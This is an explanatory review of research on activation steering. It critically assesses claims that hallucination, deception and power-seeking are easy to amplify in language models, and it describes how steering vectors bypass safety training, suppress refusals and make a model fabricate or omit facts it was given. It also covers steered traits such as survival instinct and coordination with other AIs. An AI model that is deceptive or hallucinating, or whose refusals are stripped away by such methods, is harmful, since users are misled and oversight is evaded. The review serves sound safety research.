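# How easily hallucination, deception and power-seeking can be steered in language models, and what that means for misuse

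## What is activation steering, and when is a behaviour steerable?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it writes. It leaves the model's trained parameters unchanged, so the original behaviour returns when the vector is removed. Researchers developed the technique partly to study what models represent and partly to make them more truthful or less toxic, but it can also make a model worse. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested fifty behaviours and reported that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest to amplify, which suggested to them that steering could unalign a model with few resources. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "easiest" means, because researchers use several measures that can disagree.

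### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes the steps. A tokenizer turns a token such as "cat" into an ID number, such as 1777, and a lookup table turns the ID into a vector. The vector passes through a series of layers, each of which changes it based on the other tokens in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model from 2023 that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

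A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Unlike its parameters, they differ from text to text. Each layer computes a change to the vector it receives and adds that change to the vector, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that every later layer reads and adds to. The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because later layers process an outside addition as if earlier layers had produced it.

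### Making and adding a steering vector

To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on texts that show a trait and on matching texts that don't, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

To use it, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model writes:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the model's state without steering, h' is the steered state, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector acts.

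Suppose a model had only two activations per token. They average (3, 0) over texts with the trait and (1, 2) over texts without it, so v = (3 − 1, 0 − 2) = (2, −2). Partway through a new answer, the model's state is (2, 1), midway between the two averages. With α = 0.5, the steered state is (2, 1) + (1, −1) = (3, 0), the average for texts with the trait. With α = −0.5, it is (2, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 2), the average for texts without it. The same vector can therefore amplify or suppress a trait. With α = 3, the state becomes (8, −5), which is unlike anything in either group. One hypothesis Braun offers is that strong steering ruins the text because the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

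Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a vector from a single pair of prompts by subtracting the model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". The steered model continued the opening "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, which shows the behaviour in one prompt and not in the other, so topic and wording cancel in the subtraction. On held-out questions about hallucination, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinating answer an average probability of 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the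 vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted.

Steering doesn't always work this well. In the same test, adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, moved the figure from 0.63 to 0.60, slightly the wrong way. The subtraction produces a vector from any set of texts, but whether that vector changes the behaviour depends on whether the model represents the trait as something close to a single direction. Braun thinks this is true of some traits, but says it is almost certainly false that nearly all traits work this way.

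### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two familiar ways of adapting a model, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting adds an instruction or some examples to the input, and fine-tuning changes the model's parameters through further training. Steering leaves both the input and the parameters unchanged.

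| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input text | The parameters | The activations, during a run |
| Access | Somewhere to type | The parameters, or a developer's training service | The activations while the model runs |
| Data | An instruction, perhaps a few examples | Usually many example answers | Contrasting texts, sometimes a single pair |
| Computing | An ordinary run | Training | Ordinary runs to build the vector, then one addition per token |
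| To undo it | Delete the prompt | Restore the old parameters | Stop adding the vector |

Making a steering vector takes less computation than fine-tuning, though fine-tuning a small model doesn't take much either. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one to make a vector. Steering also needs little data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and found that the simple difference of averages kept a relatively large part of its effect when built from only a few examples.

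Steering requires more access to a model than prompting does. Someone using a model through a website or a paid programming interface sends text and gets text back, while the activations stay on the company's machines. To add a vector, a person has to run their own code between two of the model's layers. The developer can do this, and so can anyone a provider gives access to the model's internals or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can freely copy, run and alter.

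For many purposes, steering works less well than prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts on a combined scale from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894 and the difference of averages 0.239. Yang and colleagues tested newer methods and a wider set of side effects, and found no activation steering method that beat their prompting baseline on effect without doing more collateral damage. These results don't necessarily apply to deception, because both studies drew their concepts from an automatically labelled list that, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, leans toward individual words. Models readily mention the Golden Gate Bridge when asked, but prompting may work less well for traits that their training discouraged. When Panickssery and colleagues used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to ask for hallucination, the score went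 from 0.54 to 0.52, whereas the vector alone had raised it to 0.78.

### Hallucination, deception and power-seeking

Hallucination is stating invented or unsupported claims as fact, such as citing a court case that doesn't exist. Dropping a digit in a long multiplication is just an error. The distinction is blurry, but a useful test is whether the claim had any basis, since an invented claim can turn out to be true by luck.

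Deception is trying to make someone believe what the model represents as false. A model that repeats an outdated population figure misleads its reader, but this isn't deception if the model doesn't represent the figure as false. A model can also deceive with true sentences if it selects them to leave a false impression. Power-seeking is trying to gain or keep influence, resources or freedom from correction beyond what a task needs. A software agent that requests permission to edit the only file it needs to change is not power-seeking. If it takes control of the whole server instead, it may have misread the instruction, which would be an error, or it may keep trying to gain more control than its tasks require, which would be power-seeking.

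Hallucination, deception and power-seeking are all different from answering a harmful request, since a model can accurately explain how to make a poison without inventing anything, misleading anyone or gaining power. Willingness to answer harmful requests is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of such requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) computes this rate by having a second model sort each reply as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. A model steered toward deception might still refuse harmful requests. However, Li and colleagues found that vectors for quite unrelated traits can change the attack success rate by overlapping with the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that largely determines whether a model refuses.

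The definition of deception depends on what the model represents, but most tests measure only what it writes. For example, one question in a widely used set, which Braun reproduces, asks the model whether it would say that it communicates its true motives even when doing so hinders its goals. The answer "No" counts as willingness to manipulate people. A vector that makes "No" more likely has changed how the model describes itself, but this does not show that the model would now deceive a person.

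### How a judge model scores an answer

Researchers usually have another language model score free-form answers. Bas and Novak used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score 50,000 answers from 0 to 100 against a written rubric for the trait. For each answer, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4.1 gave each one, rather than taking the single most likely score. For example, a 70 per cent probability of 80 and a 30 per cent probability of 60 would give a score of 74. They used separate calls to rate coherence (whether the answer is fluent and consistent) and relevance to the question.

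An answer can get a high trait score and still be a bad answer. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steers models toward explaining things by analogy, guards against answers that score high by packing in keywords until they are hard to read. Yang and colleagues' figures for the smaller Gemma model show how much quality can fall as a trait score rises. The difference-of-averages vector raised the concept score by 0.31 points out of 2, but lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Someone who saw only the concept scores would conclude that the vector works weakly, and would miss that relevance and fluency each fell by nearly as much as the concept score rose.

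Studies differ in whether they combine their ratings of a steered answer. Wu and colleagues merge three ratings into a harmonic mean, so an answer that scores 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency gets 0 overall instead of the 1.33 an ordinary average would give. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scores trait and coherence separately and considers only steering strengths that preserve at least 90 per cent of the baseline's coherence. Separate scores are more informative for judging misuse, because a merged score can't distinguish a fluent answer without the trait from a garbled answer full of it.

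Coherence scores can mislead when the target trait is hallucination, because some of them count hallucination as a defect. *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes the absence of hallucinations in its definition of coherency but also steers toward hallucination, so successful steering can lower the coherency score. *ORBIT* (2026) avoids this by instructing its judge to ignore factual correctness when rating coherence. *ORBIT* also compared two judges from different companies on the same answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.86 for coherence and 0.775 for the target traits, which is good agreement, but two judges could still rank closely matched traits differently.

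### Four meanings of "steerable"

A behaviour might count as highly steerable because steering reaches a high trait score, raises the score far above the unsteered model's, or beats the prompting baseline, which is the score the model reaches when someone asks for the trait in words. It might also count because steering is consistent, meaning that the vector shifts the model in the intended direction on a large share of inputs. Invented figures for two behaviours show how these criteria can give different results.

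| | Politeness | Boasting |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 60 | 5 |
| Score with a prompt | 90 | 40 |
| Highest score with steering | 85 | 65 |
| Gain over the unsteered model | 25 | 60 |
| Gain over the prompt | −5 | 25 |
| Inputs that move the right way | 95% | 70% |

Politeness reaches a higher top score and is more consistent, but boasting is ahead on both measures of gain. The pattern is similar in Bas and Novak's data, where the misaligned traits have lower peak scores than personas and style cues, but some of them show the largest gains over prompting.

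A strong average effect can hide inputs that steering moves the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) define steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's average preference for the trait-showing answer, plotted against the steering coefficient. If 60 per cent of inputs move by +3 and 40 per cent by −1, the average is +1.4, even though steering backfires on two inputs in five. When Tan and colleagues examined individual inputs across 40 datasets, they found several datasets in which almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. Some of the variation depended on whether the trait-showing answer was labelled A or B, which is unrelated to the trait.

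The right measure depends on the kind of misuse. Somebody who wants one convincing false article can generate twenty and keep the best, so the highest score matters much more than consistency. An operator running a deceptive chatbot for thousands of people needs the vector to work nearly every time. The gain over prompting matters in both cases, because it shows what steering adds to what anyone can already do by typing. This gain is also the easiest measure to inflate, because the vector looks stronger when it is compared with a poorly written prompt. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the smaller Gemma model, a fixed prompt template raised the concept score by 0.77 points, while prompts written by a language model for each concept raised it by 0.96.

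## What did the fifty-behaviour study find?

Bas and Novak tested an unusually wide range of behaviours to find out which kinds respond to steering and whether anything about a behaviour predicts the result. They released the study in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026 under a new title, *What Can We Actually Steer?* Earlier studies had mostly tested a few related traits at a time, which made it hard to compare, for example, deception with a preference for em dashes. The claim that hallucination, deception and power-seeking are especially steerable comes mainly from comparing steering with prompting, which worked much worse for misaligned traits than for most others.

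### One small model, fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak arranged the five categories of behaviour from the most superficial to the most complex. Style and format cues, such as writing in capital letters, are the most superficial. Persona archetypes such as pirates, athletes and vegan advocates come next, followed by psychology's five standard personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism). The misalignment behaviours include sycophancy, deception, manipulation, hallucination and power-seeking, along with the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing are the most complex, because imitating a real person requires knowledge of their life and work as well as how they speak.

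The researchers did all the steering at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. For each behaviour, they used five prompts designed to bring it out and five designed to bring out its opposite or a neutral answer. They paired every prompt with 20 questions, for 200 examples, and used the difference between the two sets' averages as the steering vector. The method comes from Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. *Steering at the Source*, which applies the same method to the same model, prints its prompts in full. In one pair for hallucination, the first prompt tells the model to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't know something, and the second tells it to acknowledge its limits.

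For the prompting baseline, Llama and a GPT-4 model each received the question after a single sentence that began "You are" and described the persona. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers for the trait, coherence and relevance. The setup gave steering an advantage, because the vector came from ten prompts written to draw out a contrast, while the baseline used one stock sentence. A stricter test would have compared the vector with the five positive prompts used to make it.

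### Scores by category

The average trait scores were:

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

The text gives no average for style and format cues. Among the other four categories, steering did better on personality and misalignment than on personas, which were supposed to be simpler, so the results don't follow the order of complexity. Bas and Novak therefore divide behaviours instead into internal dispositions, which they think steering can shift, and external knowledge, which they think it can't supply.

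Steering towards misalignment beats prompting by an average of only 1.9 points, and the text gives no margin of error for that figure. Personality traits have a higher average score and a larger gain over prompting. Going by these averages, it is easier to make the model neurotic or agreeable than to make it misaligned.

Steering keeps up with prompting on misalignment largely because prompting did badly there. Prompted Llama scored between 87.9 and 89.1 in three of the categories, but only 69.4 for misalignment. If prompting had reached 88 there too, steering would have trailed it by about 17 points, much as it did for pirates and athletes. Still, 69.4 isn't a low score in itself, since a one-sentence prompt was enough to get a good deal of misaligned behaviour out of Llama, at least in the answers that counted towards the average.

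### Hallucination, power-seeking and the missing figure for deception

The results for single behaviours vary much more than the averages. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points relative to prompting, and power-seeking and sycophancy also showed some of the largest gains. The psychopathic trait scored lower with steering than with prompted Llama. Marie Curie and the role of doctor were among the targets that lost 40 to 60 points. Among the formatting behaviours, double spacing responded well to steering, but capital letters often scored worse than with a prompt.

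Bas and Novak don't say whether the gain of more than 60 points is over prompted Llama or prompted GPT. They chart the two comparisons separately in their appendix, and in both captions they mention hallucination as a trait that steering amplifies well. Either way, a gain that large on a scale that stops at 100 means the prompted model scored below 40.

If the model was Llama, most of the other misaligned traits can't have gained much. Suppose the category held ten of the fifty behaviours. An average gain of 1.9 points would then make a total of 19. If hallucination alone gained 60, the other nine lost 41 points between them, or between four and five points each on average. Since power-seeking also gained, the remaining eight must have lost more than that on average. On this reading, "misalignment is easy to steer" would apply to only a few traits, and to hallucination far more than the others.

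It is less clear how steerable deception is. The discussion lists it with hallucination and power-seeking as among the most steerable traits, but the results section lists hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy as the traits with the largest gains. Neither the text nor the captions give a number for deception. The discussion also contrasts these traits with complex formatting constraints, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. The text reports no result for that constraint either, so the contrast is less well supported than the discussion suggests.

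### When the prompted model won't play the part

Steering can show a large gain over prompting because steering works well or because prompting works badly, as it may when training has discouraged the trait. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor, and a judge model deducted points from a starting score of 5 whenever an answer was out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often made them openly aggressive instead of cunning.

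The result from Yi and colleagues fits the pattern in the fifty-behaviour study, where prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.1 at playing public figures and 69.4 at misalignment. However, Yi and colleagues had models act in a story rather than answer questions in character, and many of their models were far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. Hallucination may be even harder to get by prompting, because a model that knows the answer to a question has to ignore it and invent another.

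Harmless traits can also show large gains from a low starting point, so a large gain is not enough to show that a model has a hidden drive. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested feature steering, which strengthens features identified inside a model, on a Llama model of about the same size. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Emotional and creative behaviours, such as humour, scored low without steering, presumably because exam questions seldom call for them, and steering raised their scores strongly.

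Bas and Novak left refusals out of the averages instead of scoring them as 0, which further complicates the comparison. Suppose a prompted model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and scores 80 on the other 40. Its reported average is 80, but it would be 32 if refusals counted as 0. A steered model that answers every question and scores 70 would lose to prompting by 10 points with refusals left out, but win by 38 with them counted as 0. Leaving refusals out may therefore have hidden some of what steering adds, which is answers to questions the prompted model would have refused. It also means that outright refusals can't account for the 60-point gain, as long as GPT-4.1 recognised them as refusals. If so, the low prompted scores must come from answers that showed little of the trait, such as an accurate answer from a model told to hallucinate.

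They also discarded answers for which GPT-4.1 put less than a quarter of its probability on a number. Some of those answers may have been too garbled to score, in which case discarding them would have made steering look more effective than it was. They don't report how many answers each rule removed.

If a model won't hallucinate when prompted to but does when a steering vector is added, the vector gives the user a real gain over the prompt. But a better prompt would shrink that gain without changing how the model represents hallucination, so the size of the gain can't establish that this representation is especially accessible.

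### What stronger steering did

Bas and Novak varied the steering coefficient to find the best strength, scoring the answers at each value. Trait scores rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero under the strongest steering. Trait scores probably fall at high strengths because incoherent answers can't express much of any trait.

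This experiment ranked the categories differently from the comparison against prompting, in which personality traits averaged 90.8 and persona archetypes 67.1. Here, persona archetypes and style cues had the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours "peak lower and decay earlier". The two results are hard to reconcile. A peak score can't be lower than the average over the same range of steering strengths, so if both experiments measured the same thing, personality traits peaked at 90.8 or above and persona archetypes peaked higher still, despite averaging only 67.1. The experiments may have used different questions or strengths, but the text doesn't specify which strength produced the category averages.

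Steering produced much lower-quality responses than prompting. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The relevance rubric also penalised hallucinations, so for that trait a lower relevance score partly reflected successful steering.

Examples in *Steering at the Source* show roughly what such scores mean, although its rubric is slightly different. Under that rubric, an answer that makes some sense but rambles has a coherence of 50. In one example, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, towards humour and asked it how to recycle household items. At a coherence of 45.6, the answer was still a numbered list of tips, but the tips kept turning into half-finished jokes about film stars. At 10.7, the answer ended in a long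 run of the word "like".

With an average coherence score of 49.3, half the answers could have been fluent and half unreadable. That would matter to someone who can generate many answers and keep the best, but the text gives only averages. It also doesn't establish whether the answers with high trait scores were the coherent ones, so the 71.3 for misalignment could include many answers that were unmistakably misaligned but useless for deceiving anybody.

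There is some reason to expect any steering to make a model perform worse. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that even slight steering increases cross-entropy on the training data, which means the model gets worse at predicting the text it learned from. The result concerns overall performance and does not show how much a particular answer suffers. *Steering at the Source* found that coherence collapsed sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. This matters because the kind of misuse that worries Bas and Novak involves amplifying traits. MMLU scores stayed within half a per cent for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. It was therefore better to rate coherence directly, as Bas and Novak did, than to rely on a standard knowledge test.

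How much steering reduces output quality also depends on where the vector is added. *Steering at the Source* measured the highest average trait score that steering could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, that score was 26.4 at one point in a layer and 56.3 at another point in the same layer. Bas and Novak tried only one location, so their quality figures may be worse than a more careful search would give. Their ranking of behaviours could also change if different behaviours have different best locations.

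### Looking for a predictor

Bas and Novak tested whether the difference between the positive and negative examples predicts how well a vector will work. They expected a bigger difference to make a better vector, but across the fifty behaviours the correlation between that difference and the trait score under steering was only −0.045. With fifty points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the test rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. It is also unclear which difference they used, because they describe it in one place as a gap between activations and in another as a gap between the trait scores of the examples.

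The amount of data mattered more. Vectors made from more examples could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed, even though the average gap between positive and negative activations shrank as examples were added. The researchers attribute this to extra examples averaging out noise. However, the chart for this experiment shows only the vegan persona, and the text gives no separate figures for hallucination, deception or power-seeking.

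### Counts and captions that disagree

Several details of the paper are inconsistent. Bas and Novak report 200 examples for each of fifty behaviours, which makes 10,000, but they give the total as 2,000. They report 1,000 evaluation prompts per behaviour and 50,000 answers altogether, which is only enough for one method, but they compare steering with two prompted models. They call the prompted GPT model GPT-4 in the methods and GPT-4.1 in the results. They name fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it. The chart of coherence and relevance has the caption for the trait-score chart.

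Most of these are probably writing errors, but one affects the main comparison. The caption for the chart of gains over prompted Llama gives the baseline as LLaMA-2-70b, an older and much larger model than the Llama 3.1 8B named everywhere else. If this is a typo, the comparison is unaffected. Otherwise, the chart compares two different models as well as two methods, so the gains for hallucination and power-seeking can't be attributed to steering alone.

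### From steerability to misuse

Bas and Novak call their results on misalignment "alarming". They argue that hallucination, deception and power-seeking must have distinct, coherent representations in the model that are easy to amplify. From the 60-point rise in hallucination, they infer that adversaries could use steering vectors as a "computationally efficient method to unalign models". They write that someone with access to a model's activations can bypass its safety training through simple arithmetic on the residual stream, without retraining the model. They conclude that developers need to secure model weights and access to activations. They also suggest that the findings could be used defensively, to build a classifier that detects when a model's activations are moving towards those typical of hallucination or sycophancy.

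This argument is weakest where it moves from trait scores to bypassed safety training. The study measured how strongly answers showed a trait, but it reports no attack success rate. Because it treated refusals as missing data, its averages can't show whether steering made the model refuse less often. It also didn't test whether steered answers deceived anyone, or whether a steered model working as an agent tried to gain control of anything. Coherence was only about halfway up the scale, so judging the claim of efficiency requires counting usable answers as well as the resources needed to make the vector.

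The researchers acknowledge that they steered only one small model, and that larger models may respond differently. They chose layer 15 based on earlier work, and suspect that syntax and abstract traits may be easier to steer at different depths. They also warn that GPT-4.1's scores may reflect how detectable a trait is rather than how well steering worked, which would favour caricatures over subtle, realistic answers. This would matter most for deception, because a lie that a judge model spots at once is usually unconvincing.

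The paper reports no check of GPT-4.1 against human raters. *Steering at the Source* checked a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that three people agreed with it in 92.8 per cent of comparisons of which of two answers showed more of a trait. But in each pair, the judge had scored one answer above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. Agreement on such obvious cases is good reason to trust a 60-point gain, but much weaker reason to trust the 1.9 points by which steering beat prompting on misalignment as a whole.

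## Do other experiments find hallucination, deception and power-seeking easy to amplify?

Other researchers have amplified all three traits, but their experiments give little evidence that these traits are easier to amplify than most. When one team steered six traits on the same kind of question, hallucination rose the least. Deception rose sharply in a large model but not at all in a small one. Nearly all the evidence on power-seeking comes from questionnaires, which show how a steered model answers questions about itself but not what it would do.

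### Broad comparisons

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and found an early reason to distrust any simple ranking of behaviours. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on many inputs, and some behaviours hardly responded at all. But steering tended to work well on the same datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, a quite different model, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

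That conclusion could support or undermine Bas and Novak's ranking. If some behaviours are easier to steer in any model, the ranking might hold well beyond the one small Llama model they tested. But if a dataset's wording determines how well it steers, the ranking partly reflects how well the questions were written. Telling these explanations apart would require steering the same behaviour with several independently written datasets.

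Misaligned traits didn't stand out in Tan and colleagues' 2024 results. Their chart of 13 representative datasets, apparently ordered by steerability, has corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) at the steerable end, and narcissism and willingness to use force for good ends at the other. They also found that a vector made under one prompt tended to work less well under another if the unsteered model behaved very differently under the two. The correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it suggests that steering would be harder to misuse, since misuse would involve pushing the model towards things it doesn't normally do.

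In AxBench, the benchmark in which Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked far better than steering, prompting's advantage was greater on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 out of 2 on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and 1.07 with 9 billion, while steering with the difference of averages scored 0.24 on both. The larger model followed instructions better, but its activations were no easier to steer.

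Later work has improved the steering methods without overturning that result. *AxBench* had found that steering worked poorly with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled those scores by choosing features for their effect on the model's output. Even a tripled score would be below 0.6 on the larger Gemma, compared with 1.07 for prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher on AxBench than the difference of averages, but prompting still scored higher.

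The same method did beat prompting in all three models on three other tests, which covered personality, emotion and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. So prompting seems better at making a model talk about a topic, while good steering can be better at changing its disposition. This is similar to Bas and Novak's distinction between dispositions and knowledge, and it is another reason to doubt that AxBench's results apply to misaligned traits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises AxBench for not organising its concepts by domain. But neither AxBench nor these two follow-ups singled out deception or power-seeking, so the evidence on those has to come from narrower studies.

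### Steering against hallucination

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, ran five steering methods on three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the fifty-behaviour study. They steered towards less hallucination, less bias and less refusal of harmful requests, and checked the results on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. Their main measure was the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that steering closed:

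effectiveness = (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

For example, if steering raises the share of a model's answers that are free of hallucination from 60 to 80 per cent, it closes half the gap to 100 per cent, so its effectiveness is 0.5.

Suppressing refusal worked best, and two of the five methods had an effectiveness above 0.5 on every model except the smallest. Effectiveness at reducing bias never exceeded 0.2, and the results for hallucination varied widely. Siu and colleagues separately tested whether models contradicted text the user supplied and whether they made unsupported claims, which is closer to what people usually mean by hallucination. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, steering had essentially no effect on unsupported claims in Gemma or Qwen, but two methods improved Llama's accuracy by roughly half.

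So steering reduces hallucination unusually well in the model that Bas and Novak chose. If it also increases hallucination unusually well in that model, their 60-point gain may be partly due to the choice of model.

The results also depend on how strongly the model is steered. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions too much. When they dropped this rule, steering had more effect on refusal and hallucination, but its side effects often more than doubled. Bas and Novak's steered answers had low coherence, which suggests that they steered much harder.

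The side effects were large even with the rule in place. Sycophancy, needlessly prolonging conversations and other social behaviours worsened most, by up to 76 per cent, while reasoning scores hardly changed. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political answers, by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Steering Llama against contradicting the supplied text left it partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at simple moral judgements, even when the researchers applied the vector only to prompts resembling the ones they were targeting.

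Two methods reduced unsupported claims in Llama, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text while the other increased them. This suggests that hallucination may not be a single thing inside the model. A vector that increases one kind of hallucination may therefore leave another kind unchanged, or even reduce it.

None of this directly contradicts Bas and Novak, because Siu and colleagues never tried to raise hallucination. They warn against treating the gap between refusal and hallucination as evidence that harmful steering is generally easier than helpful steering.

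### Is it easier to raise a trait than to lower it?

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered hallucination and five other traits in both directions. Their method tries to capture differences that an ordinary steering vector misses. Suppose one activation takes the values −1 and 1 on texts without a trait, and −3 and 3 on texts with it. The two groups differ in spread, but both average 0, so subtracting one average from the other, as an ordinary steering vector does, gives 0. If the researcher first drops the minus signs, the averages become 1 and 3, and their difference is 2. Pham and colleagues do something similar on a large scale. They multiply the activations by a random matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, shrink the negative ones, add the steering vector to that list and then convert the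 result back.

They tested Gemma 2 9B on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per trait and recorded the average probability of the answer that shows the trait. The last two columns of the table divide each change by the largest possible change, because a trait that starts at 0.67 can rise by only 0.33.

| Trait | No steering | Lowest | Highest | Share of possible fall | Share of possible rise |
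|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 33% | 27% |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 80% | 70% |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 72% | 8% |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 71% | 57% |
| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 57% | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 49% | 47% |

Hallucination was easy to lower but harder to raise than any other trait in the table. An ordinary difference-of-averages vector raised it even less, from 0.29 to 0.30. The samples are small, and Pham and colleagues report the best of two strengths in each direction, which makes every trait look slightly easier to steer. Still, if hallucination were among the easiest traits to amplify, it should have risen more than this.

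Panickssery and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with the same kind of question. In their test, adding the hallucination vector moved the model twice as far as subtracting it. So neither raising nor lowering a trait seems to be easier in general. The result depends on the method as well as the model. With random projection, steering achieved a larger share of the possible fall than of the possible rise for all six traits, but with ordinary vectors the reverse was true for four of the six.

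There is a better reason to expect hallucination to rise easily in free text. A model can hallucinate more just by writing something confident and unfounded, whereas hallucinating less requires it to have learned the answer or to detect that it hasn't, and a steering vector can't supply a missing fact. Multiple-choice questions remove this difference because they supply both answers.

The free-text results fit this argument, though the comparison is rough. When Pham and colleagues steered towards truthfulness on TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by about four points, from 38.5 to 42.7 per cent in a small Gemma and from 34.9 to 39.1 per cent in Llama 3 8B. The sample was 81 questions, which also supplied the examples for the vector. In the other direction, the best support for Bas and Novak's result is probably the hallucination score of 56.3 in *Steering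 at the Source*. *Steering at the Source* used the same model and made the vector in much the same way, but its answers were readable.

For hallucination, there is little difference between what a model writes and what it does. An invented court case in an answer is already harmful because it misleads any reader who relies on it, whatever was going on inside the model. It is less clear why a steered model invents things. It might have lost access to the right answer, or it might still represent the right answer but write a different one, which would be closer to deception.

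### Deception when the truth is in the prompt

Researchers have to know what a model takes to be true to show that steering makes it deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) puts the truth in the prompt. Each prompt gave Llama 3.1 70B a scenario and a fact, and a user then asked about the fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction. Luikham made one set of steering vectors from instructed deception and another from uninstructed deception. GPT-4.1 mini then scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication (stating something false) and for omission (leaving out what matters).

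| Prompt | Type of deception | No steering | Vector from instructed deception | Vector from uninstructed deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instruction to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

These effects are large. In the lower half of the table, the model had been given the fact and explicitly told to be honest. Without steering, it almost never fabricated anything or left out anything important, so ignorance can't explain the false answers it gave with steering. These results are the clearest evidence that steering can make a model contradict something it has just read.

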